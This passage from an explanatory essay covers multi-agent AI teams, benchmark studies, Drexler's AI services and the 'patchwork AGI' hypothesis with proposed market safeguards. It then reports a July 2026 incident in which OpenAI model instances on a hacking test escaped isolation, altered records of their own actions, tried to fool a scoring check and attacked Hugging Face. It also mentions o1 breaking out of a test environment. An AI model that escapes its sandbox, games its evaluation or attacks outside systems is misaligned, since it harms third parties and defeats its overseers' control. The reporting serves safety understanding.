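A sub-agent might read 100,000 tokens of web pages and send back 1,000. The lead agent then works from a hundredth as much text and none of the activations the sub-agent computed while reading. If the sub-agent saw that a director had just resigned but left this out, the lead agent has no way of noticing the omission. This loss comes with the design's main benefit, which is that the team can read far more than would fit in one context.

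In the 2025 system, sub-agents could not coordinate with each other, and the lead agent could not redirect them while they worked. The lead agent waited for the whole batch to finish, so one slow search could delay the team, as one slow chip delayed Llama 3's training.

The team is therefore fairly unified in its aims, which come from the lead agent, but its members know different things. Because they exchange only text, they could run on different continents.

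### Anthropic's result

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. When asked to identify board members, the team found them, while the single agent ran slow searches one after another and failed. Working in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

The team used many more tokens. By the company's count, a single agent uses about four times as many as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's gain may therefore come from using more tokens, and we can't tell from the comparison how well one agent would do with the same number.

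Anthropic has a financial interest in this result because it sells the research feature and charges developers by the token. It published neither the test questions nor the scores, so a 90.2% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. But it also reported drawbacks that do not help sales. It found teams a poor fit for work whose parts depend on each other, including most programming, and warned that only valuable tasks would justify the cost.

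### One agent and several on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT tried to make the comparison fairer in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They took nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, organised each in five ways and tested them on six benchmarks. The expanded 2026 version covers 260 configurations. All of them used the same prompts and tools, and the researchers aimed to give them equal budgets of reasoning tokens.

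| Arrangement | How it works | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents work alone, and the system joins their answers without checking them | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate for three rounds | 26.1 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator, or lead agent, directs three sub-agents and checks their work | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs sub-agents that also message each other | 44.3 |

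On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied enormously between tasks. The next table shows the changes relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's score | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Analysing companies | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
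| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Working at a command line | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The finance tasks divide easily. One sub-agent can read the news about a merger while another goes through official filings and a third estimates the effect on operations. A single agent has to do these in turn and tends to explore each one less.

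In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and makes the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent can already see the inventory. The team used its budget on messages about a three-step task. All four kinds of team did worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, and the best of them, the hybrid, scored 39.1% lower.

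The token budgets were probably less equal than they look. Kim and colleagues report that centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall, but with less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens. This implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens in total. The comparison may therefore have favoured the teams, which would make their losses more striking and their gains less impressive.

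The study's best-known figure for errors is that independent teams "amplify" them 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These multipliers measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, as estimated from the agents' transcripts, rather than the increase in failed tasks. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for single agents, and checking by an orchestrator prevented most of that increase.

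### The 45% rule and newer models

Kim and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that a team helps if a single agent solves less than about 45% of the tasks and hurts if the agent solves more. A strong agent leaves little for the others to add, while the overhead of coordination remains.

The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 tests on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But each test used only 20 tasks, and the other results include clear exceptions. On Workbench, single agents scored well above 45%, yet decentralised teams still did 5.6% better.

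The statistics behind the threshold are weak too. The researchers calculated it from estimates of how much additional agents help and how quickly that benefit shrinks as the single agent improves. Neither estimate differs reliably from zero once the analysis allows for the small number of benchmarks. The researchers describe the effect as their most robust finding, but the estimate that passes this check mainly shows that teams do better on tasks that single agents also do well on.

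They also tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 alone scored 45%, and its best team scored 48%. Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. These results fit the rule and show that newer models can still gain from teamwork on web research, though with only 100 questions, GPT-5.2's three extra points could easily be luck. For each of the three models, the study's formula wrongly predicted that the hybrid arrangement would do best.

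Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The single agent did the whole job, while the team split it between an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a second agent that operated the database and a third that advised on company policy. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent typically did.

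The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 comparisons that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. Across the 12 comparisons in the main analysis, the team's success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. The rule predicted that the team would win in two cases, where the single agent solved about a third of the tasks, but the team lost by 13 and 22 points. In a smaller test without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as many tokens.

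This team had a serious handicap because its orchestrator wasn't given descriptions of the tools that the database agent used. As a result, it ordered actions that didn't exist or left out necessary details. Only a quarter of its orders to change the database went through exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a repair that raised this to 72% in a small trial, but they did not repeat the experiment with it. They also used mostly small, cheap models. Their results are good evidence that a badly informed orchestrator can ruin a team's performance, and weaker evidence against teams in general. A conversation with one customer also offers little work to do in parallel, so this was a hard test for any team.

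### How much faster a team can be

Even on a task that divides well, some work has to happen in order. Suppose a research job takes one agent 100 minutes: 10 for planning and writing the final answer, and 90 for searches that any number of agents can share. Ten agents finish the searches in 9 minutes, so the job takes 19 minutes, about 5.3 times faster. Adding more agents doesn't shorten the 10 minutes of planning and writing, so the job can never be more than ten times faster.

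Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work divides perfectly among n agents, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

Here p is 0.9. The formula leaves out coordination time, but a lead agent has to write instructions for each sub-agent and read its report. Suppose this adds one minute per sub-agent.

| Sub-agents | Time without coordination | Speed-up | Time with coordination | Speed-up |
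|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 minutes | 2.5 | 43 minutes | 2.3 |
| 10 | 19 minutes | 5.3 | 29 minutes | 3.4 |
| 30 | 13 minutes | 7.7 | 43 minutes | 2.3 |
| 90 | 11 minutes | 9.1 | 101 minutes | 1.0 |

With one minute of coordination each, about ten sub-agents is the best number, and 90 are slightly slower than one agent alone.

Measured coordination overhead can be higher. The centralised teams that Kim and colleagues tested needed 3.8 times as many turns as a single agent. If coordination made every part of the example take 3.8 times as long, ten agents would need about 73 minutes and would be only 1.4 times faster than one.

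A high speed-up can also be misleading. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a paper on training research teams, separates a team's total work from its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. Suppose a lead agent takes 10 steps and starts five sub-agents that take 20 steps each. The total is 110 steps, but the critical path is 30, so the speed-up is 3.7. It would still be 3.7 if all five sub-agents ran the same searches and four of them added nothing.

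Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, faced this problem when it trained its model Kimi K2.5 to direct a "swarm" of sub-agents. Most lead agents learn to delegate from written instructions, but Moonshot used reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the lead agent's reward as

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish.

The first term rewards success at the task, the second rewards working in parallel, and the third rewards getting every sub-agent to finish. The last two help the model discover parallel work early in training. Moonshot then gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so the model could not earn rewards by starting sub-agents it didn't need. The company has not released enough detail for others to reproduce the method.

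In an independent test, *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 kept more sub-agents running at once than any other model, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The benefit depended more on how well the lead agent divided the work than on how many sub-agents it started.

Someone also has to pay for all the work a team does, however short the critical path is. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord asks whether the cost of running agents is growing as fast as the length of the tasks they can do. According to a summary in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a forum page about his essays, his answer is that the cost may be growing even faster. If so, using a team, which multiplies the tokens again, makes sense mainly when speed or a better answer is worth a lot.

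### Teams of a hundred

Coordination sets a practical limit on the size of many teams. Kim and colleagues found that turns rose faster than the number of agents, and concluded that on a fixed budget, agents in teams larger than three or four have too little left for their own reasoning. Their formula predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, but they fitted it to averages from much smaller teams. When they tried up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied teams that build web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, each additional agent raised both total tokens and tokens per agent.

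A different design may push the limit much higher. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), no lead agent assigns jobs. Agents publish messages in a shared datastore and cite the ones they build on, which helps them find the messages that matter without reading everything. Performance kept improving up to 128 agents. Other designs levelled off or got worse, which the researchers attribute to agents having to read more and more messages.

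This team can also keep working when it loses members. With a dropout rate of 80%, eight agents still scored 22% on one benchmark, compared with 2% for one agent. A rival system that sent every result through a single coordinator lost more than half of its score at a dropout rate of 20%. A group with a shared datastore avoids the weak point of a hierarchy, which is its dependence on a lead agent.

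*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The experiment with 128 agents makes this route somewhat more plausible, but it tested only one design on a few benchmarks, and its team was very far from being able to replace a large organisation.

### Whether a stronger model makes teams unnecessary

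A sceptic could reply that teams only make up for the weaknesses of current models. If one model could hold all the material in its context and use it well, nobody would need to compress it into reports.

A single agent that made perfect use of its context could do at least as well as a team with the same thinking budget, because it would have all the information in the team's messages and more. Yang and Shi cite a 2026 study by Tran and Kiela that supports this. When thinking budgets were equal, the single agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest. Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than letting the older model use twice as many tokens.

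However, a stronger model also makes a stronger team. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company on BrowseComp-Plus. For all three companies, a weak lead agent with strong sub-agents did slightly better than a strong lead with weak sub-agents. The gains of the two Gemini 3 models suggest that teams can remain useful for web research as models improve. None of these experiments used the leading models of autumn 2026, so the balance may have shifted since.

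Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a single model will always be at a disadvantage to a team of specialists because it has to find one set of weights that suits every task. In their analysis, learning gets harder as the number of dimensions grows, which is roughly the number of ways problems can vary. To halve its errors in 20 dimensions, a model needs 2^20 (about a million) times as much data. A specialist whose tasks vary in only five dimensions needs 2^5 (32) times as much.

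This comparison gives the specialists a large advantage because it assumes that something already sends each task to the right specialist, while the single model has to learn without knowing how the tasks divide. Real models can learn such divisions, as DeepSeek's V3 does when its router picks experts. The argument also has little bearing on the teams in these experiments, because most were instances of one model. They did better because of extra tokens, separate contexts and parallel work.

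Of these, parallel work is the hardest for a better single model to replace. A longer context lets an instance remember more, but doesn't make it write faster. At the 21 tokens a second that DeepSeek's users received, one instance writes about 75,000 tokens in an hour, and ten write about 750,000. Faster chips would reduce the difference in waiting time, but ten instances on the same chips could still explore more in an hour than one. A user with an urgent question that can be split into parts may therefore choose a team, even if a single agent could answer it for less.

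## Drexler's AI services and the patchwork AGI hypothesis

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the members of a team and gave it a task. A much larger network could grow across the economy, with AI systems from many firms passing work to each other. It might eventually do anything a person can do, even if no single member could. Eric Drexler described a future of this kind in 2019, and researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a different version in 2025. Both accounts concern whether advanced AI would act as a single agent, not where it would run, since the systems could be spread across several continents or share one data centre.

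### General ability without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) started from how people develop AI. Research and development consists of tasks, such as designing a network, training it and testing the result. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it can automate these too, and each improvement will speed up the next. Drexler therefore agreed that AI could rapidly improve AI, but he expected this to happen across an industry of tools, without any program rewriting itself.

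Drexler called the products of this industry services. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document, and then stops. He called the full range Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, and it includes the service of developing new services. This development service is meant to replace artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that can do any intellectual work people can do. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler wrote that "comprehensive" has the same role in CAIS as "general" has in AGI. If no service exists for a task, the system can develop one on request.

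Translation shows how a service could be superintelligent and still limited. An AI translator would benefit from knowing more law, history and chemistry than any person, but it would only take in one text and return another. Drexler wrote that such components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination", because training them harder for quality and speed would discourage them from using their computing power for anything else.

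Drexler also separated learning from use. A manufacturer of self-driving cars can collect data from all its cars, train a new version, test it and send it to every car, so the cars don't have to learn while driving. With N cars, the manufacturer gathers a given amount of experience N times as fast as with one, and the training cost per car is 1/N of the total. This part of his account fits today's language models well, because developers train them centrally and their weights normally stay fixed in use.

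A system with thousands of services needs a way to find the right one. Drexler suggested representing both tasks and services as lists of numbers, or vectors, so that similar ones lie close together. A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Suppose the first number in a vector stands for language and the second for law, and a request to translate a contract is (0.6, 0.8). The request's similarity is 0.6 to a general translator at (1, 0), 0.8 to a legal adviser at (0, 1), and 0.96 to a legal translator at (0.8, 0.6). The legal translator therefore gets the job. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers per vector. Drexler pictured services as tiles that cover the space of tasks, with gaps where nobody has developed a service yet.

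Drexler thought the case that all these services would amount to one agent was very weak. There is no standard way to combine several agents' preferences, and agents that compete may get a result that is worse for all of them. A client can also ask one service to criticise another's plan, which would be pointless if they were the same agent. A service that is a fixed function from input to output cannot collude, because it cannot negotiate. This safeguard against collusion is weaker for today's agents, which can keep notes and exchange messages.

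### Whether tools become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs that only give advice will lose out to AIs that act. The essay argues against a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky's example of an advice-only AI was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but leaves the decision to the driver. The essay also lists Drexler's report as an opposing view.

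Branwen's economic argument is that people slow things down. By Amdahl's law, if a person who approves trades accounts for half of the delay, a better algorithm can at most double the speed, so the firm has a reason to remove the person. People can also make the results worse. When chess players began to work with computers, they chose most of the moves themselves, but by around 2007 human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

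Branwen also argues that acting makes an AI more intelligent. A system that can choose which examples to study needs fewer of them. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also choose to only give advice, so given enough data to learn when action helps, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

Branwen's argument about intelligence does little to weaken Drexler's position, because Drexler's model includes agents and learning through action doesn't require goals that outlast the task. A self-driving car acts in the world, but its task ends at the destination. AlphaGo's choices during self-play concerned only Go.

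The economic argument is stronger. Drexler replied that basic research could run quickly with little supervision, since its results do not act on the world directly, and that human guidance is part of making a useful product. He also claimed that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. But the owner of a trading firm might gain a great deal by giving an agent the open-ended goal of making money. Drexler mentioned such "money-maximizers" and said they would present particularly difficult problems. He thought that people would probably build AGI agents unless someone actively prevented it, and he hoped that powerful services would come first and help to control them.

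The forum comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* agrees with Branwen that tool AIs tend to become agents, but doubts that this counts against building them. Anyone who knew how to build a safe general AI could probably use the same methods to build an unsafe one, so every approach carries this danger.

Developers have since put great effort into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to customer demand. It also mentions that OpenAI's model o1 broke out of a test environment to fix a faulty test. As far as anyone can tell from the incident, o1 was trying to finish its assigned task and had no long-term plan. The incident still casts some doubt on Drexler's expectation that stronger optimisation would keep a system within its task, because it shows that a system can exceed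 its limits when it is focused on the task.

Drexler also overestimated how specialised the services would be, since one language model now often supplies many of them. This makes some of his safeguards less reliable, because a service may share the faults of the one it checks if both run on the same weights.

### How a patchwork could become general

Drexler mostly described services that people develop and direct. But in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues worry that general ability could appear in a network without anyone intending or noticing it. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. A patchwork AGI would be a group of agents that can do this together, though none can alone.

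The argument begins with the uneven skills of current models, which may solve a PhD-level problem and then fail at an easy one. Tomašev and colleagues add that most models cannot manage software tasks that would take a person more than about three hours. The leading models can now handle longer tasks. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out shortly before the DeepMind paper, although a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

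A model that can complete long software tasks isn't necessarily good at everything. But the patchwork AGI hypothesis requires a period in which a network has general ability and no single model does. The faster single models improve, the shorter that period is likely to be, and it may never happen.

Agents must also be able to supply skills that other agents lack. They can differ in their training, tools and scaffolding, which is the program around a model that controls how it works through a task. Scaffolding built for one field often makes an agent worse at others, so it creates specialists even when the underlying models are similar.

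Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report. Agent A takes the request and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines everything into a summary. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone.

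The example is less convincing than it looks, because the agents fail alone mainly because they lack tools. A developer could give a single agent tools for search, document reading and code, as many now do. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams gained most on financial analysis, but their members had the same tools as the single agent. A more persuasive example would involve a skill that one model has and another cannot acquire from a tool alone.

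Lower cost is supposed to keep specialized models in use. A leading model is too expensive for most jobs, so firms often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if prices fall, a custom model may remain slightly cheaper. Branwen's essay quotes the opposite argument from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that the economy contains so many kinds of task, and they change so quickly, that nobody could write special software for all of them. Drexler's answer would be to automate the development of that software.

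Low cost explains why many different agents might exist, but it doesn't show that they would reach general ability first. A firm will look for the cheapest competent agent to check a routine invoice, but it has good reason to pay for the best model available when no cheap agent can do the task.

The agents also need to find and understand each other, which common protocols make easier. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents exchange requests. If adding an agent to a business remains expensive, the network will stay sparse. Tomašev and colleagues compare this with electricity and computers, which lowered measured productivity while firms reorganised and raised it only later. If the protocols make connections nearly free, the network could grow faster than its safeguards. Even with a protocol, an agent can request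 the wrong thing, as Yang and Shi's badly informed orchestrator showed.

Finally, the network needs a way to assign work. General ability might build up slowly as agents gain skills, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. It might even arise without an orchestrator if agents can look up and buy each other's skills. People could also fill some gaps. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs or physical work.

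These premises make a patchwork AGI possible. There is good evidence for separate skills and working protocols, but it doesn't show whether a network will reach AGI before a single model does.

### Specialists or copies

Human organisations benefit because their members can work in parallel and specialise. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food, no matter how many books he owned. They describe a possible loop in which specialisation saves resources, the group uses the savings to grow, and its larger size allows further specialisation.

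They also acknowledge that the gains of today's AI collectives often come from parallel work. The members are usually general models with different instructions, so their specialisation is superficial. Whether a group of identical models can achieve more than the sum of its members is still an open question, and Genewein and colleagues see arguments on both sides.

AIs may be less specialised than people. A chemist needs years to become a lawyer, so it makes sense to hire both. A general model can switch from chemistry to law when its instructions change, and a developer can copy a trained skill as easily as downloading a file. Specialist models will still be worthwhile if they are much cheaper, or if training for one skill makes a model worse at another.

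Tomašev and colleagues allow for a patchwork whose members are all copies of one model, and suggest that this would reduce conflict within the group. But "patchwork" is a less useful description of such a group, because if its members differ only in their instructions, contexts and tools, it resembles one general worker doing many jobs at once.

Researchers could test whether a group of AI models needs different kinds of model by replacing each member with a copy of the strongest one, while keeping the tools, organisation and computing budget the same. The differences between members were important if the group then does much worse, and unnecessary if it does just as well. The test wouldn't show whether the copies share goals.

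### When a group has its own judgement

A collective can also become an agent in its own right. Both DeepMind papers draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agency, in which an organisation can hold beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members. For example, suppose three AI agents vote on whether a company should buy a supplier, and the rule is to buy only if the deal is both profitable and legal.

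| | Profitable? | Legal? | Own recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | No | Don't buy |
| Agent 2 | No | Yes | Don't buy |
| Agent 3 | Yes | Yes | Buy |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Don't buy |

If the company takes a majority vote on each question and then applies the rule, it buys the supplier, although two of the three agents would advise against it. Testing each agent separately would not reveal what the group will do, because the decision also depends on the voting procedure.

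Genewein and colleagues treat group agency as a route to superintelligence, by which they mean a system more capable than large human organisations. They assume that the group's members already have general ability, unlike those in Tomašev and colleagues' patchwork hypothesis. Rapid progress in single models therefore weakens the patchwork hypothesis but makes this route more plausible, because it brings models with general ability closer.

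They describe two forms that a collective might take. In a market, auctions and prices would coordinate the agents, and nobody would need to understand the whole. In a centralised organisation, an AI chief executive could speak to every employee without going through layers of managers. That would remove some of the distortion in human hierarchies, but the executive's context would hold only a small part of their answers, so a large organisation would probably still need some hierarchy.

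These collectives could become very large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. After ten years of this growth, developers could run ten billion instances for each one they can run today, more than the number of people on Earth. This assumes that spending keeps rising and that each instance needs no more computing power than now. More instances would help only to the extent that their work can be divided.

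In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the much stronger claim that the picture of a single, self-improving mind is "almost certainly wrong". They expect the next explosion to come from societies of people and AIs, and they argue that earlier leaps in intelligence were social too. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let people accumulate knowledge, and writing supported institutions that outlasted their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy.

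They also point to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out their thoughts before they answer. In an earlier study, members of the team found that these models' reasoning often resembles a debate among different perspectives, with questions and corrections. This style became more common even though developers had rewarded the base models only for right answers. When the researchers strengthened it, accuracy improved, which suggests that the debate helps the models reason.

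This evidence about reasoning supports a future of many agents less well than Evans and colleagues suggest, because the debate happens in a single context, with one set of weights and one reward. If one model can reproduce the benefits of a debating team, there is less reason to build teams. The historical comparison has a similar weakness. People could not enlarge or copy their brains, so cooperation was their main way to become more capable, but AI developers can improve the individual model as well as the group.

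Evans and colleagues are more persuasive about what happens if large societies of agents do form. They expect agents to copy themselves to work on parts of a problem, let those copies create further groups, and then merge the results. Developers would then have to design institutions as well as agents. A courtroom works because the roles of judge, lawyer and jury have clear rules, whoever fills them. Similarly, a government might run an AI that audits companies' hiring algorithms for discrimination, and other institutions might check the auditor.

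### How anyone would know

A patchwork AGI would have no release date, so developers couldn't test it before release as they can a single model. Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and which agents communicate. A stable cluster that exchanges a lot of information might be turning into an "intelligence core", especially if it is gaining resources and its problem-solving suddenly improves.

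Each sign is hard to measure. Agents may disappear, return as copies or act through others, so an observer could easily miscount a cluster's members. No company can see all the traffic between agents that belong to different firms. It is also hard to show that a task is beyond any single agent, since an agent may fail only because it had fewer tools or less time than the group.

With equal tools and computing budgets, the way the hardest tasks first get done would help to distinguish the accounts.

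| What first completes the hardest tasks | What it would support |
|---|---|
| One instance of a general model | A single general system |
| Many copies of one general model | Growth through parallel work |
| A designed team of different models, when copies of the best one fail | Specialisation, though by design |
| A network of different firms' agents that nobody designed as a whole | The patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues fear |

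The result would have to repeat across many fields, because a single task might suit one arrangement. Recent successes seldom allow such a comparison. Genewein and colleagues list a system in which agents compete to propose new uses for existing drugs among the most ambitious AI projects of recent years. Researchers designed that competition, so it is evidence that teams of agents can be useful for science, but not that an unplanned network is becoming general.

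### Markets with rules

Safeguards are most urgent for an unplanned patchwork, because no developer could add them beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues propose making agents trade in controlled markets with four layers of protection: market rules, safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation. They expect some layers to fail and hope the others will not fail in the same way.

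The market would be a sandbox, meaning that agents could reach the outside world only through monitored channels. Each agent would have a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof record would store its transactions. Firewalls would separate kinds of work, so an agent that runs code could not freely contact one that handles private data. If activity rose suspiciously fast, automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop part of the market.

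Fees and bonds would also discourage harm. An agent that filled a shared database with text 95% the same as existing entries would pay a high fee, because near-duplicates make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. Before a risky job, an agent would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI judge found malice or negligence. If an agent could gain £10,000 by cheating and had a one-in-five chance of losing its bond, the bond would have to exceed £50,000 to make cheating unprofitable. A bond that large would still deter the agent only if it cares about losing money, or if its owner does and can control it.

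Tomašev and colleagues argue that such a system may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators could inspect transactions instead of trying to understand the inside of one mind. This is an advantage if harmful cooperation leaves a visible trace, but it may not. Economists have found that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages, by reacting to each other's prices. Tomašev and colleagues propose monitors that would look for suspicious patterns as well as messages, with secret thresholds so that agents could not stay just below them.

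The market also has to compete with less careful alternatives. Safety checks take time and money, so buyers may prefer agents that skip them. Certificates could let safe agents charge more, but only if buyers value the certificates. An agent is useful largely because it can affect the outside world, but every channel that lets it do so is a possible escape route. People could approve important actions, but a busy market might produce far more requests than they could read, and a capable group of agents might learn to manipulate them.

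Whoever runs the identity system, the records and the circuit breakers would have great power over the market. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might take control of these systems and turn them off or use them as a weapon. They also accept that developers have not yet fully built many of the measures. Even a well-built market would not govern agents that work together privately on one company's servers, or agents that find a way to communicate outside the permitted channels.

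## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack: isolated instances that organised themselves

Instances of two OpenAI models found an unofficial channel of this kind in July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of instances, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the members of a designed team, these instances had to find each other and work out what to do together.

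Two long accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The METR report is by two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. These three had access to the messages and to the reasoning that the instances wrote out as they worked.

### A request for help

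The test, ExploitGym, gives an instance a program with a known security flaw. The instance has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow a break-in, which ExploitGym's designers estimate is true of 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, have never received a correct answer from any model. OpenAI's figure may be lower because models can sometimes get the right answer another way.

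Late on 8 July, an instance that had decided its task was impossible posted a request for help, naming itself PHASEONE10841 after the task. Within three hours, 53 instances had posted 1,188 messages, and they soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed from it that a second check would examine the record of each run and fail any instance that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI wasn't running that check. As far as METR could tell, the instances could have got a perfect score just by submitting their flags. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for a way to fool this check. During the incident, instances got round their isolation and altered some of the records of their own actions.

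The instances became interested in Hugging Face because they hoped to find out there how the test was scored. On 11 July, one instance reported a way into the company's systems, and hundreds of others stopped their work to join in. METR looked at the 533 instances that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90% took part. By that afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. OpenAI reports that the instances gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and copied four private code repositories.

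At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the instances stopped at once. By early that morning, the attack's eleven most important coordinators had all stopped. METR doesn't know why, but suspects some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining instances on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack with its own test.

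### Names, jobs and vetoes

By the end of 13 July, the instances had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the messages METR could sort by type, over half shared information or ideas and more than a quarter made requests. Only about 5% directly coordinated work, for example by claiming a job or telling others to stop. The board was therefore more like the shared datastore in the 128-agent experiment than a lead agent's chain of command.

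Most instances used a consistent name, so that others could reply to them. Instances with the same task often formed a team. They shared more than 5,000 files, many of them tools that others could use straight away. When the attack began, they divided it into "lanes", and a few instances assigned the others to lanes.

The most prominent coordinator before the attack was an instance with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger thinking budget. It arrived about ten hours after the first message, and PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes so it could take over the research. It then sent hundreds of assignments to other instances, which often passed on parts of the work. METR estimates that it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier.

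METR also randomly sampled 30 runs and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly a half. Either way, the coordinator's influence spread well beyond the instances it contacted directly, but most of the board's assignments came from other instances.

The instances also developed rules to avoid interfering with each other. An instance could declare itself the owner of a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a team kept a file that only one member, B, was supposed to change. The file disappeared and B didn't answer. Another member, D, had a backup but hesitated, asking in its reasoning, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" D checked what a third instance had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and uploaded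 the backup when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D.

The rules didn't always work so well. One instance proposed a riskier action, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. But a veto could also stop something the task rules had failed to prevent. One instance asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. The instance that had found the way into Hugging Face vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first instance obeyed.

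### Instances that took risks for others

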